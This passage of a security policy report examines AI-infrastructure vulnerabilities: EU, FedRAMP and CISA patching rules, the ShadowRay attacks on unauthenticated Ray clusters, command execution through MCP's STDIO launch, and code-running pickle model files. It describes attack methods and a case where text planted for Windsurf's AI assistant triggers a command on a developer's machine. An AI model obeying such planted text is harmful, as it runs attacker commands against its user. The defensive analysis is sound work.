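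Given this gap, a reachability tool can report that it found no path, which would be wrong for a video server. Or it can assume that the program may run everything inside OpenCV, which is safer but brings back most of the warnings the operator wanted to rule out. Monitoring which code runs on a live server would help with common file formats, but ordinary customers may never upload a JPEG2000 video, so the decoder might not run even once in months of monitoring.

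Developers of language-model software have many such flaws to assess. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) cites a finding by Liu and colleagues that these projects often depend on packages with known flaws. A project can depend on a package without running its faulty part, so this finding does not show how many of the projects an attacker could harm.

### What an imperfect filter leaves behind

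These numbers are made up for illustration. A scanner finds 500 flaws on a company's servers, attackers could exploit 5% of them, and a reachability tool wrongly clears 10% of the exploitable ones.

500 × 0.05 = 25 exploitable flaws

25 × 0.10 = 2.5 exploitable flaws marked "not affected"

If the tool correctly clears the 475 harmless flaws, the company has 22 or 23 left to fix. The other two or three exploitable flaws are among about 478 recorded as "not affected". An auditor who checked 50 of those records at random would have about a one-in-four chance of finding at least one of them. If the tool wrongly cleared 30% of the exploitable flaws, seven or eight would be missed.

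Using the filter can still be the right choice. Suppose the company has time to patch only 100 of the 500 flaws. If it picked them at random, it would fix about five of the 25 dangerous ones and leave 20. With the filter, it can fix every flaw on the shorter list and leave two or three dangerous ones. The filter does more harm than good only if the company would otherwise have patched nearly everything.

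### The EU's Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) applies to software and hardware products on the EU market. From 11 December 2027, manufacturers may offer these products only "without known exploitable vulnerabilities" (Annex I, as reproduced by SpringLex). The Act defines an exploitable vulnerability as one that an adversary could effectively use under practical operating conditions. A manufacturer could therefore sell a product containing a faulty decoder that it never runs, and a well-supported "not affected" statement would be useful evidence that the flaw is not exploitable.

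Accepting an exploitable flaw is much harder to reconcile with this wording. Manufacturers still have some room to argue, because the annex ties the requirement to their own risk assessment and adds "where applicable".

Article 13 of the Act also requires manufacturers to exercise due diligence when they use other people's components, including free open-source ones. A manufacturer that finds a flaw in a component must inform its maintainers, deal with the flaw in its own product and share any fix it has written. It must also keep an SBOM, but this need only cover top-level dependencies. A company that sold a product built on vLLM could apparently meet this minimum by listing vLLM and leaving out OpenCV and the FFmpeg inside it.

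The Act places lighter duties on "open-source software stewards", which are foundations and similar organisations that support open-source projects over the long term. They must have a documented security policy, cooperate with regulators and meet some reporting duties, but regulators cannot fine them. Companies that sell products built on the open-source code bear most of the responsibility. Companies that only offer an online service, like the chat provider in this report's first example, generally fall outside the Act.

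Manufacturers have had to report attacks since 11 September 2026, as NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) confirms. The duty covers flaws that attackers are actively exploiting and severe incidents that affect a product's security. Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) explains the deadlines:

- within 24 hours of becoming aware, an early warning to the EU's cybersecurity agency and a national response team
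- within 72 hours, a fuller notification
- within 14 days of a repair or mitigation becoming available, a final report on an exploited flaw (for a severe incident, within a month of the 72-hour notification)

According to non-binding guidance that the European Commission published in July 2026, a manufacturer counts as aware once an initial assessment gives it reasonable certainty. Breaches of the Act can bring fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

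Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* points out that this duty also covers products that were already on the market and continues after the manufacturer has stopped supporting them. Manufacturers have to fix flaws only during the support period, so they may have to report an attack on an old product without having to fix the flaw it exploited.

The EU has since made smaller changes around the Act, including a correction of obvious errors in June 2025, according to the Council of the European Union's *Legislative Acts and Other Instruments* (2025). Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* records that a provision of the EU's new AI omnibus law has aligned the AI Act's cybersecurity requirement with the Cyber Resilience Act since 2 August 2026.

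### FedRAMP's accepted vulnerabilities

FedRAMP certifies cloud services for US federal agencies, and its new rules contain a formal category for accepted flaws. FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Evaluation and Reporting* (2026) first requires a provider to evaluate whether an attacker is likely to exploit each flaw, whether an attack could reach it from the internet, and how much harm federal agencies would suffer. The harm rating runs from N1 (minimal) to N5 (debilitating for several agencies).

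The ratings determine how quickly the provider should act. FedRAMP has four classes of certification, A to D, and FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Detection and Response* (2026) gives these limits for Class C, counted from the end of the evaluation:

| Expected harm | Likely exploitable, reachable from the internet | Likely exploitable, not reachable from the internet | Not likely exploitable |
|---|---|---|---|
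| N5: debilitating for several agencies | 2 days | 4 days | 16 days |
| N4: debilitating for one agency, or disruptive for several | 4 days | 8 days | 64 days |
| N3: disruptive for one agency | 16 days | 32 days | 128 days |
| N2: narrow effects | 48 days | 128 days | 192 days |

The recommended time limit for the most urgent flaws is 12 hours for Class D providers and four days for those in Classes A and B. A provider can meet the limit without a patch by reducing the expected harm to a lower rating, for example by switching off the affected feature.

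A provider must classify a flaw as "accepted" if it does not, or will not, fully mitigate or repair the flaw within 192 days of the evaluation. The provider must then explain why it accepted the flaw and state the flaw's current harm rating, whether it is likely exploitable and whether an attack could reach it from the internet. The provider no longer has to give a date for the next improvement. FedRAMP advises agencies to concentrate on overdue and accepted flaws rated above N2, and generally to review an accepted flaw only when the provider adds it to the list or the agency reassesses its own risk.

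The vLLM case shows how long a wrong evaluation could stand under such rules. If a provider had evaluated the decoder flaw on 9 September 2025, the day it became public, and judged it unlikely to be exploited and narrow in effect, the provider's 192 days would have ended on 20 March 2026. That is 46 days after vLLM's developers announced that attackers could use the decoder to take over a server. The provider would have had to notice the vLLM advisory on its own and evaluate the flaw again.

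FedRAMP's definition of reachability suits nested flaws well. A flaw counts as reachable from the internet if data from the internet can trigger it, even on a machine with no internet connection. A flaw in a video decoder behind a gateway meets this test because the gateway passes the customer's request to the decoder.

Providers could adopt the rules from July 2026, and they became mandatory on 7 December. FedRAMP (2026) explained that it had planned to wait until June 2027 but moved the date up to match a new CISA directive. Providers that need more time have until 7 March 2027 to comply or lose their certification. According to FedRAMP, an update on 13 October 2026 changed only the rules' cross-references to other security controls.

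### CISA's catalogue and its deadlines

CISA has kept a public catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited since 2021. Federal civilian agencies had to fix each listed flaw by a set date. CISA's directive *BOD 26-04* (2026) replaced this system on 10 June 2026. The deadline now depends on whether the affected machine is publicly exposed, whether the flaw is in the catalogue, whether an attacker could automate the whole attack, and whether a successful attacker would gain full control. These four yes-or-no questions give 16 combinations of answers.

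If all four answers are yes, the agency has three days and must also check whether anyone has already broken in. Other combinations allow up to 60 days, and for the least urgent flaws an agency can wait until the machine's next scheduled major upgrade or rebuild, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*. An agency can also get more time by taking a machine off the internet. At one large agency, only 1% of flaws fell into the three-day group, according to Paubox's *CISA orders agencies to patch the most dangerous flaws within three days*.

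This system may work less well for flaws in nested libraries. CISA answers every question except the one about exposure, and it does so once for each CVE. An agency that ran a video model on vLLM between September 2025 and February 2026 would have had only CISA's answer for the decoder's CVE, which rated the attack as not automatable. It would have had that answer only if it knew the decoder was there.

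The US and EU rules also differ in whose knowledge matters, which *Vulnerability Coordination* (2024) discusses in detail. In the United States, a flaw becomes more urgent when CISA adds it to the catalogue. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, the manufacturer must report an attack once it knows of one, even if no authority has listed the flaw.

FedRAMP allows less flexibility for flaws in CISA's catalogue. Providers should repair these by CISA's due date even if they have already fully mitigated them, although FedRAMP's notice allows exceptions for valid technical reasons.

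### When a record is good enough

The main argument for written records is that patches cost money and can break things, as vLLM's upgrade did on FIPS servers. A company that patched all 500 flaws in the example above would run that risk 475 times for no gain in security. FedRAMP similarly observes in its rules that most flaws scanners find are unlikely to be exploitable.

But records go out of date. In August 2026, CISA's catalogue included a flaw with a 2015 CVE number and a two-week deadline, according to the compliance site compliancehub.wiki. An operator might reasonably have accepted that flaw years earlier, because an attacker can use it only after getting into the machine. VEX authors can confirm an old statement by updating its date, but CISA's minimum requirements do not include an expiry date. FedRAMP's advice to look at accepted flaws mainly when they are new makes agencies less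 likely to notice a change.

Issuers also judge their own products. FedRAMP leaves the evaluation to the provider and recommends no method. It expects careless providers to suffer more attacks, and it threatens the certification of those that misjudge flaws recklessly or on purpose. An attacker may already have the agencies' data by the time a mistake comes to light. Coalfire's *FedRAMP NTC-0014* reports that critics fear providers will concentrate on meeting the reporting requirements without becoming more secure.

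Judging flaws one at a time can also miss attacks that combine them. An attacker could take over a vLLM server by combining the leaked memory address with the decoder flaw. On its own, the leak looked like an untidy error message, and the decoder flaw looked hard to exploit reliably.

CISA's 2022 paper on justifications explicitly excludes chained attacks that involve future or unknown risks. It also lets authors declare a product "not affected" if an attacker would have to exploit another flaw first. FedRAMP does better because it asks providers to consider how a new flaw interacts with those they already know about. That step would not have helped a provider whose scanner had missed the bundled decoder.

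These objections are strongest for code that handles files or requests from strangers. Operators of such code should do more than argue that nobody will reach the flaw. They can remove the decoder or reject videos at the gateway, then test whether the block works. A written record is usually enough for an unused tool in a container that no outside request can start, as long as someone rechecks the record whenever the container or its configuration changes.

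### More flaws, and less time to judge them

AI-assisted search is adding to the number of flaws that operators have to assess. When CISA issued its June directive, it cited AI's effect on the number of flaws found, Inside Privacy reports. CISA (2026) also warned that AI may shorten the time between a patch's release and the first attacks, but its announcement gave no figures for either effect. VulnCheck's counts show a steep rise in CVEs in 2026, although the company could trace only a small part of it to AI tools.

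These counts measure how many flaws people find, not how many remain unfixed, so they do not prove that AI-assisted discovery has overtaken repair. But when there are more findings to assess, an equally accurate tool will miss more dangerous flaws. If the company in the example above received 1,000 findings instead of 500, its tool would wrongly mark about five dangerous flaws "not affected" instead of two or three.

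The time limits are also a problem. FedRAMP gives Class C providers 128 days to address a flaw that they consider unlikely to be exploited but disruptive for one agency. VulnCheck's latest median time to first exploitation is 80 days, so if a provider misjudges such a flaw, attackers could well use it before the limit expires.

Well-staffed maintainers can keep up with many reports, as Mozilla did with the bugs AI found in Firefox. Mozilla could also ship the fixes directly to its users. A fix to a nested library such as FFmpeg must first pass through other projects, so operators stay exposed for longer.

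## Flaws that maintainers call intended behaviour: Ray and the Model Context Protocol

Some flaws stay open because the maintainers do not consider them flaws. Until November 2025, Ray, a program that spreads AI workloads over many machines, had no login and ran code for anyone who could reach it over the network. Its maker, Anyscale, disputed the CVE on the grounds that running code is Ray's purpose. Anthropic took a similar position in April 2026 on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard it created for connecting models to tools. Both companies left it to others to prevent unauthorized access. Attackers have since taken over Ray clusters on several continents, while the confirmed attacks on MCP's launch mechanism involve a single product.

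### How Ray runs submitted code

Training a large model takes more computing power than one machine has. The open-source framework Ray lets a developer write a Python program and spread its work over a cluster, a group of machines that act together. One machine, the head node, distributes work to the others. The developer uses the cluster by submitting a job, which consists of a command and any files it needs. The command can start any program. *Security*, a page of Ray's documentation, points out that Ray does not distinguish between a tuning experiment and the installation of a rootkit, a tool for hiding an intruder.

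Users submit jobs through Ray's Jobs API, which runs alongside its dashboard, a web page for monitoring the cluster. Before version 2.52, neither had a login. Ray treated every request as coming from an authorised user, ran the command and made the output available.

Ray's developers expect users to secure their own clusters. The documentation tells them to run only trusted code, on an isolated network behind strict network controls or a proxy that authenticates requests. Ray does not isolate jobs from one another, so teams that need to keep their work separate must use separate clusters. The documentation makes "platform providers", meaning whoever supplies the machines, responsible for the network. In a small company, the developer who starts the cluster may be its platform provider without realising it.

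Users did have a warning. In spring 2024, Ray's documentation already advised them to be extremely careful about what could access a cluster.

### Why Anyscale disputed the CVE

Researchers at the security company Bishop Fox found the missing login in August 2023, and attackers have exploited it since the following month, according to Wiz's *CVE-2023-48022*. The CVE followed on 28 November, at about the same time as four others for Ray. Anyscale replied two days later in *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023). It had already fixed the other four but called them bugs rather than vulnerabilities.

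One of the four allowed a malformed request to the dashboard to run code. Anyscale argued that anyone able to send that request could also have submitted the same code as an ordinary job, so the bug gave an attacker no additional power. Whether a bug gives someone additional power is a sensible test of whether it is a vulnerability. But Anyscale's conclusion follows only if everyone who can reach the dashboard is entitled to run code on the cluster, which is true when the cluster is well isolated but not when it is on the open internet.

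Anyscale also said it had not added a login because it feared that users would trust one too much and neglect the network around the cluster. It accepted that others might reasonably disagree, and promised to add authentication in a future release as an extra layer of defence. That release came almost exactly two years later.

When a vendor objects to a CVE, the record stays public with a "disputed" tag, which notes the disagreement without settling it. NVD's *CVE-2023-48022 Detail* (2023) includes Anyscale's position that the report is irrelevant because Ray is not meant for use outside a strictly controlled network. OSV's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023) stores the dispute in a machine-readable field, next to a severity score of 9.8. A scanner could therefore show the warning, downgrade it or hide it, depending on how its makers handle disputes. Red Hat's *CVE-2023-48022 ray* (2025), a separate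 entry opened in August 2025, rates the flaw as high severity.

The record is also a poor guide to who is at risk. It lists only Ray 2.6.3 and 2.8.0, although later releases had no login either. NIST and CISA both classify the flaw as server-side request forgery, in which an attacker tricks a server into sending requests on their behalf, rather than as a missing login. For two years the record listed no fixed version because none existed. An operator who saw the warning had to inspect the network around the cluster, which a scanner that compares version numbers cannot do.

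### The ShadowRay attacks

In March 2024, Oligo Security, which sells software that detects suspicious behaviour in running programs, disclosed attacks on Ray clusters, naming the campaign ShadowRay. In *ShadowRay 2.0*, Oligo researchers Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025) write that the attackers compromised thousands of exposed servers to mine cryptocurrency and steal passwords and data. They describe the campaign as the first known to target AI workloads. Ray's maintainers responded with advice on configuration. The release notes for Ray 2.11 list a new command that checks for ports open to the public, but the Jobs API still had no login.

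In early November 2025, Lumelsky and Elbaz found a second campaign, run by different attackers, which they think may have started in September 2024. The attackers first sent a small test job to addresses across the internet. Any machine that ran it contacted a server the attackers monitored, which showed them that the machine was open. They then submitted a larger job that counted the cluster's processors and claimed about 60% of them for mining. They used Ray's own scheduler to reach every machine in a cluster. Compromised clusters also searched for other exposed clusters, so the attack spread by itself.

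When a job failed, the attackers could also read the error message in the job history on Ray's dashboard and correct their next attempt. Lumelsky and Elbaz infer that a language model wrote some of the attackers' code, because it contained tidy explanatory comments.

AI clusters are valuable targets because of their GPUs. The attackers looked for clusters with NVIDIA's A100 chips, which cost $3 to $4 an hour to rent. They gave the mining program the name of an ordinary system process and hid its GPU use from Ray's dashboard, which showed 0%. Lumelsky and Elbaz estimated that one cluster of more than a thousand machines would cost over $3 million a year to rent.

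Besides mining, the attackers found a database password that gave full access to a company's production data, and one server was connected to a drive with 240 GB of compressed source code, models and datasets. Someone who controls the machines a company trains its models on could also tamper with the models, but Lumelsky and Elbaz report no case of this.

On 5 November, GitLab removed the account that distributed the attackers' code. Within days the attackers had moved to GitHub, which blocked them on 17 November, but they had a new account there within two hours.

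Lumelsky and Elbaz write that the attackers didn't need a vulnerability because they "just used Ray's features as designed". Anyscale could agree with this description, but the two companies disagree about what should follow from it. Lumelsky and Elbaz blame the lack of a definitive patch and the assumption that users would secure their own clusters.

### How many Ray servers are exposed

Oligo's counts come from Shodan, a search engine that scans the internet and indexes the devices and programs that respond. Lumelsky and Elbaz report more than 230,000 exposed Ray servers in one passage and over 200,000 in another. They call this a tenfold increase since the first campaign, but also say they saw only a few thousand exposed servers then, which would make the increase much larger.

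These figures are better read as an upper limit on the number of clusters that attackers could take over. Some of the servers are honeypots, decoys that researchers set up to study attackers. Shodan can also find password-protected dashboards. Lumelsky and Elbaz confirmed that "a portion" of the servers were vulnerable or already compromised, but didn't say how many. Even if only 5% of 200,000 were real and open, that would be 10,000 servers.

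The count also leaves out clusters reachable only from inside a company's network. An intruder who has taken over one office computer could still use such a cluster.

### The login that Ray added

Three days after Oligo published its second report, Anyscale announced the login in *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray* (Saglam, 2025). It arrived in Ray 2.52.0 on 26 November 2025. The operator generates a token, a secret string, and copies it to every machine in the cluster and every computer that sends it jobs. Ray drops any request that doesn't include the token.

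Saglam wrote that authentication would ship as "opt-out", but Ray 2.52.0 left it off unless the operator set an option. An operator who upgraded without changing any settings was as exposed as before. The default led to another CVE, which the security company Miggo lists as CVE-2025-34351. VulnCheck's *Anyscale Ray v2.52.0 Token Authentication Disabled by Default Insecure Configuration* treats the default itself as the flaw and scores it 9.3 under CVSS 4.0.

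Other projects vary in their default security settings. TorchServe, a program for serving PyTorch models, turns on token checks by default and writes the keys to a file when it starts, according to PyTorch's *TorchServe token authorization API*. Apache Pinot, a database for analysing large amounts of data, ships with all security off so that new users can get started quickly. Apache Pinot's *Security* advises them to enable at least authentication and encryption before they move beyond development.

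Ray's defaults became stricter in the second half of 2026. By mid-November, the documentation for Ray's current release described authentication as on by default for local clusters from version 2.59. Two weeks later, its development documentation covered the next step, in version 2.61.

| Ray version | Cluster that a Python script starts on one machine | Head node that an operator starts by hand |
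|---|---|---|
| Before 2.52 | No login exists | No login exists |
| From 2.52 | Login is off unless the user turns it on | Login is off unless the operator turns it on |
| From 2.59 | Login is on, and Ray creates the token | Login is on if the machine already has a token. Otherwise the cluster starts without one and logs a warning |
| From 2.61 | Login is on, and Ray creates the token | Login is on, and the head node refuses to start without a token |

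The change in 2.59 mainly protects developers working on their own computers. An operator who sets up a large cluster by hand and misses the warning still gets an open cluster, and large clusters were the most profitable for the ShadowRay attackers. Version 2.61 closes this gap, though Ray's development documentation explains how to turn authentication off on every machine. Clusters on older versions stay as they are until somebody upgrades them.

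Everyone on a cluster uses the same token, which never expires, and an eavesdropper can read it on an unencrypted connection. The developers still describe the token as an addition to network isolation, not a replacement.

### A browser inside the boundary

Many developers run Ray on a laptop and let it accept requests only from that laptop, which appears to satisfy the documented rules. This isolation did not protect all of them, because the laptop's web browser runs code from every site its owner visits, and that code could send requests to Ray.

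Ray tried to block requests from browsers by rejecting any that contained the line of text browsers normally use to identify themselves, which begins with "Mozilla". The check failed because Firefox and Safari let a web page change that line (Saglam, 2026, *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing*). An attacker could combine this with DNS rebinding, which makes the browser treat the attacker's site and the local Ray program as the same site. The attacker could then run commands on a developer's laptop once the developer opened a malicious page or a page with a malicious advertisement.

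Anyscale treated this flaw as a vulnerability and fixed it in Ray 2.52.0. That is consistent with its 2023 position, because the attack let a stranger past the boundary Anyscale had set. CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities on 17 August 2026, almost nine months after the fix, and gave federal agencies three days to act. Saglam notes that a token would have stopped the attack, since the malicious page could neither read nor guess it.

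### How MCP starts a program

Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in late 2024 so that AI applications could use outside tools, such as a company's database, through a common interface. An MCP server is a program that offers these tools. OpenAI and Google have adopted the standard, and Anthropic gave it to a foundation under the Linux Foundation in December 2025. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Model Context Protocol includes a critical remote code execution vulnerability*, Anthropic still maintains the reference software development kits (SDKs), the code libraries that most developers use to add MCP to their applications.

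An application can reach an MCP server over a network or through standard input/output (STDIO), the text channels that operating systems give every program. In STDIO mode, the server runs on the same machine as the application. The SDK starts the server by running a command from the application's configuration, which also contains the command's arguments and some settings.

The SDK has no way to check in advance whether a command will start an MCP server. If the command deletes files instead, they are gone before the SDK detects that no server has answered. This is harmless when the computer's owner writes the configuration, because they could have typed the same command themselves. But if an application accepts the configuration from someone else, for example through a web form, that person can run commands on the application's machine.

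One example is LiteLLM, an open-source gateway that companies use to send requests to many models and to manage API keys and costs. Users could add an MCP server to LiteLLM and test the connection before saving it. Two web addresses handled the test, and both accepted a complete configuration, including the command, which LiteLLM then ran on its own machine. According to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns (CVE-2026-42271)* (2026), any valid API key, even one with few permissions, was enough to run a command this way.

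### OX Security's findings and numbers

On 15 April 2026, OX Security, which sells tools for finding software flaws, published *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers*, which calls MCP's STDIO behaviour a critical flaw at the core of the protocol. The company had made over 30 disclosures, most of which must have gone to makers of products that use MCP, and counted at least 10 resulting CVEs. The announcement also advertises new features in OX's products that detect the problem.

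The list has ten products but only nine different CVE numbers, because Bisheng and Jaaz are listed under the same number. OX marks three of the products as patched, six as "reported" and one, Upsonic, as "warning".

Attackers could reach the launch command in several ways. Agent Zero, Fay, Langchain-Chatchat and Jaaz had interfaces that let visitors supply it without logging in. LiteLLM and Bisheng required an account, but anyone could register for one on Bisheng. An attacker who intercepted a DocsGPT connection could switch it to STDIO mode. In Windsurf, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, text planted for the assistant to read could cause a command to run on the developer's computer without a click. OX also considers Cursor, VS Code, Gemini-CLI and Anthropic's Claude Code vulnerable, though attacks on these require some action by the user.

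OX also tested 11 MCP registries, where developers find servers to install. Nine accepted a harmless test entry designed to look like an attack. This problem differs from the one in LiteLLM because a person who installs a malicious server has chosen to run the attacker's program.

OX reports more than 150 million downloads, over 7,000 publicly accessible servers and up to 200,000 vulnerable instances. The announcement gives no method for any of these figures. Download counts normally include repeated downloads by automated build systems, so 150 million is not the number of users. It is not the number of vulnerable applications either, because a program that always starts the same MCP server, using a command its developer wrote, gives outsiders no way to change that command. The figure of 200,000 is nearly 30 times the number of public servers, and the announcement does not explain the difference.

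The individual findings are stronger evidence. OX ran commands on six live platforms, and several maintainers confirmed the flaws by patching them.

### Anthropic's reply and the proposed fix

OX repeatedly asked Anthropic to change the SDKs. By OX's account, Anthropic declined and called the behaviour "expected". Anthropic considered the way STDIO starts programs a secure default, and held that developers are responsible for checking any input they pass to it. Anthropic did not object when OX announced it would publish.

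There is a good case for this position. STDIO mode exists to start a program, and most programming languages have a function that does the same. If a website passes a visitor's text to such a function, engineers blame the website rather than the language. A software developer who commented under the Tom's Hardware article added that restricting the command would not stop an attacker who supplies the MCP server, because the attacker can put malicious code in the server itself and an ordinary launch command would run it.

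OX replies that one upstream change would protect every project that uses the SDKs, whereas otherwise each project has to find and fix the problem separately. It suggests that the SDKs could either use an allowlist, a short list of permitted commands, or start only servers declared in a manifest, a file that describes a program in advance.

LiteLLM has tried an allowlist. *Security Update*, by LiteLLM's founders Dholakia and Jaffer (2026), explains that the software now accepts only seven commands by default: npx, uvx, python, python3, node, docker and deno. Developers commonly use these general-purpose tools to start MCP servers, but with the right arguments each can run code of the user's choosing. Because the list restricts only the command's name, it blocks crude attacks but can miss careful ones. OX found a flaw in Upsonic that lets attackers bypass an allowlist through the arguments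 to npx and npm.

The more useful part of LiteLLM's repair is probably that only administrators can now use the two test addresses. LiteLLM can enforce this because it can identify who sent each request. The SDK could not enforce such a rule because it receives only the command, with no information about where it came from.

A manifest would offer more protection than an allowlist if an administrator wrote it, because website visitors could not add to it. A manifest would do little against malicious registry entries, because the attacker would write it along with the server. An application that lets customers add their own MCP servers would also have to let them add manifests, which would leave it as exposed as before.

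### What attackers have done in each case

On 8 June 2026, CISA added the flaw in LiteLLM's test addresses, CVE-2026-42271, to its catalogue and gave federal agencies until 22 June to fix it. The Hacker News (2026) reports a severity score of 8.7 and lists the affected versions as 1.74.2 up to, but not including, 1.83.7. LiteLLM's developers had released the fix by April, so attackers were using the flaw against servers whose operators had not upgraded. No details of the attacks are public.

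Dholakia and Jaffer stressed in April that an attacker needed a valid key, but researchers at the security company Horizon3.ai later showed that an attacker could do without one. LiteLLM handles web requests with Starlette, a Python library, and a Starlette flaw called BadHost (CVE-2026-48710) let requests skip the login. Someone without a key could therefore combine the two flaws to take over the gateway and obtain the credentials stored there for every model provider. Help Net Security found no confirmation that attackers had used BadHost in this way. eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026) reports that CISA added a Starlette flaw and another LiteLLM flaw to the catalogue in September.

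The evidence of harm is much more detailed for Ray than for MCP. Lumelsky and Elbaz watched attacks in progress, read the attackers' code as it changed and found their mining account at the top of a pool with over 100 registered miners. Oligo has a commercial interest in such findings, but GitLab and GitHub both acted on its reports. For MCP, the public evidence consists of OX's demonstrations and CISA's confirmation that attackers have exploited one product. Nobody has published evidence of a broad campaign against STDIO configurations.

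CVE-2023-48022 appears to be missing from CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities, even though two campaigns exploiting it have been documented. NVD normally marks flaws that are in the catalogue, and its page for this one has no such notice. CISA may have left it out because there was no patch for which to set an installation deadline. If so, a flaw that goes unpatched because its maintainers dispute it can stay off a list that many organisations use to decide what to fix first.

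### When a documented boundary is enough

Software has to trust someone, and maintainers are entitled to decide whom. For example, letting a database administrator delete data is not a flaw. Ray's rules were clear and public, and operators who kept their clusters on a closed network were safe from the ShadowRay attacks. Those operators could reasonably record the disputed CVE as harmless in a VEX statement.

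A Ray cluster accidentally exposed to the internet worked exactly like one on a closed network, so its owner had no reason to suspect a mistake until strangers were using it. The command in version 2.11 could reveal the problem, but only to people who thought to run it. Even users who understood the risk had to add a login using other software, because Ray did not include one. By March 2024 Anyscale had proof that many users were exposing clusters by mistake. Its warning had already failed to prevent this thousands of times, so it was a weak reason to leave the default unchanged.

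Anyscale's fear that a login would make users careless is harder to judge, because Ray had no login during most of the attacks. But the ShadowRay attackers looked for clusters that would accept a job from anyone, so even a token as weak as Ray's would have blocked them.

A safe default causes little trouble in the simplest setup. Since version 2.59, a developer who starts Ray on one machine gets a token automatically and may never notice it. On a large cluster, one machine without the token cannot join, and the whole job may fail. That risk justifies introducing the change in stages, but it is a less convincing reason for taking two years to offer a login at all and most of another year to turn it on by default for anyone.

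Anthropic's refusal is easier to defend than Anyscale's was. A login for Ray keeps strangers out while letting authorised users run whatever they like. A filter in the MCP SDKs would block some legitimate servers and let some malicious ones through. The developers of LiteLLM and the other products were better placed than Anthropic to stop the attacks, and some had left their interfaces open to anyone.

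Still, when the developers of ten products make the same mistake, the interface they share probably makes it easy to make. Anthropic could make the SDKs refuse, by default, any server that the developer has not named in the application's code. Developers who always start the same few servers would lose nothing. Those who need to accept configurations from customers would have to turn the protection off, which would at least alert them to the risk. They would still need to run each customer's server in a sandbox, an isolated environment without access to the application's files and keys, because no check on the launch command can make an unknown program safe.

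## Model files that can run code: PyTorch and pickle

By default, PyTorch saves models in pickle, Python's own format for storing objects. A pickle file contains instructions that Python follows when it loads the file, so whoever makes the file can run code on the computer of anyone who loads it. PyTorch's developers have since limited what these instructions can do, and many model developers have switched to safetensors, a format that contains no instructions. But a model download usually includes other files besides the weights, and in 2026 researchers showed that one of these, a configuration file, could also run code.

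### How pickle rebuilds an object

Python reads pickle files with a small interpreter, which *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) calls the Pickle Machine. It works through the file one instruction at a time and keeps intermediate results on a stack, adding and removing items at the top. Most instructions are simple, such as putting a number on the stack or combining items into a list. The danger comes from instructions that import a Python function by name and call it with arguments from the stack. When the instructions end, the item on top of the stack is the finished object.

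Pickle needs function calls because some objects can't be restored just by copying stored values. For example, if a model keeps its weights in a separate file, the programmer can have pickle store the name of a function that reads the file, along with the file's name. Python then calls that function when it loads the model.

The pickle format does not limit which functions a file may call, so an attacker can choose one that runs operating-system commands. The commands run as the file loads, with all of the user's permissions. Researchers have warned about this since 2011.

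Since version 1.6, PyTorch has saved its files as ZIP archives. According to PyTorch's *Serialization semantics*, the archive normally holds the weights as separate files of numbers, plus one pickle file that describes how to put them together. An attacker only has to change the pickle file, a small part of an archive that may be many gigabytes in size, and the model can still work normally afterwards.

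### What safetensors prevents

Hugging Face released safetensors in September 2022. A safetensors file starts with a header that lists the name, size and position of each array of numbers. The numbers follow, and a program loading the file only has to copy them into memory. The format has no way to import or call a function, and Kellas and colleagues consider it secure after two independent audits. They also know of no dangerous operations in GGUF, a 2023 format built to load language models quickly. ONNX and TensorFlow's SavedModel allow operations that an attacker could abuse, but nobody has observed a real attack.

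Even if a file format contains no executable instructions, the program that reads it can have memory errors, as FFmpeg's decoder did. In *AI Security at Scale*, a 2026 conference talk, Keys described a case in GPTQModel, a tool for compressed models, where values from a model file could make the GPU read outside its intended memory. Safetensors also does not protect against backdoors in a model's weights, which load normally.

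Safetensors improves safety by not allowing arbitrary Python objects, so developers who want to save more than weights, such as custom classes or training settings, have to put them in another file.

### PyTorch's restrictions

For years, PyTorch's developers warned in the documentation for `torch.load`, the function that opens saved models, that pickle was insecure and that users should not load files from untrusted sources in an unsafe mode. But the unsafe mode was the default, so the warning protected only people who read and followed it. Ray's documentation had the same weakness.

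In November 2022, PyTorch 1.13 added an option called `weights_only`. With the option on, PyTorch loads files with its own restricted interpreter, which cannot import anything and can call only the functions on a short allowlist. Those functions are enough to rebuild ordinary arrays of weights. The option gave real protection, but for two years users had to turn it on themselves.

PyTorch's developers made the restricted loader the default in test builds in November 2024 and in version 2.6, after warning users since version 2.4. In *BC-Breaking Change*, which announced the change, the developer mikaylagawarecki pointed to an intern at ByteDance who had attacked the company's own training runs, partly by inserting code into checkpoints, the files that save a model's progress during training. Pickle files can therefore be dangerous even within the company that made them.

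Files that contain only ordinary weights still load, but files that contain a whole model object now fail by default. To load some other files, including those with arrays from the numerical library NumPy, users have to add the missing functions to the allowlist. The error message includes instructions for this, but users in a hurry will probably choose the first option it lists, which is to turn the restriction off. The message warns them to do so only if the file comes from a trusted source.

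Companies can set an environment variable that forces the restricted loader on, even if a program's code turns it off. Another variable restores the old, unrestricted default, but only if the code does not specify a setting.

The new default helped the most because it protects people who know nothing about pickle. But a library can turn that protection off for its users. Kellas and colleagues found that the developers of Flair, a text-processing library, had disabled the restricted loader because it could not open Flair's own models, so anyone who loads a model through Flair loses the protection without choosing to.

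### How researchers broke the restricted loader

Ji'an Zhou and Lishuo Song, security engineers at Alibaba Cloud, found a way around `weights_only`, PyTorch's restricted loading mode, and presented it in their conference talk *Safe Harbor or Hostile Waters* (2025). The mode still accepted files in TorchScript, a PyTorch format that stores a model's methods together with its weights. Its allowlist restricted pickle instructions but not the program inside a TorchScript file, which Zhou and Song used to run commands. PyTorch's developers acknowledged the flaw, CVE-2025-32434, and made the restricted mode refuse TorchScript files.

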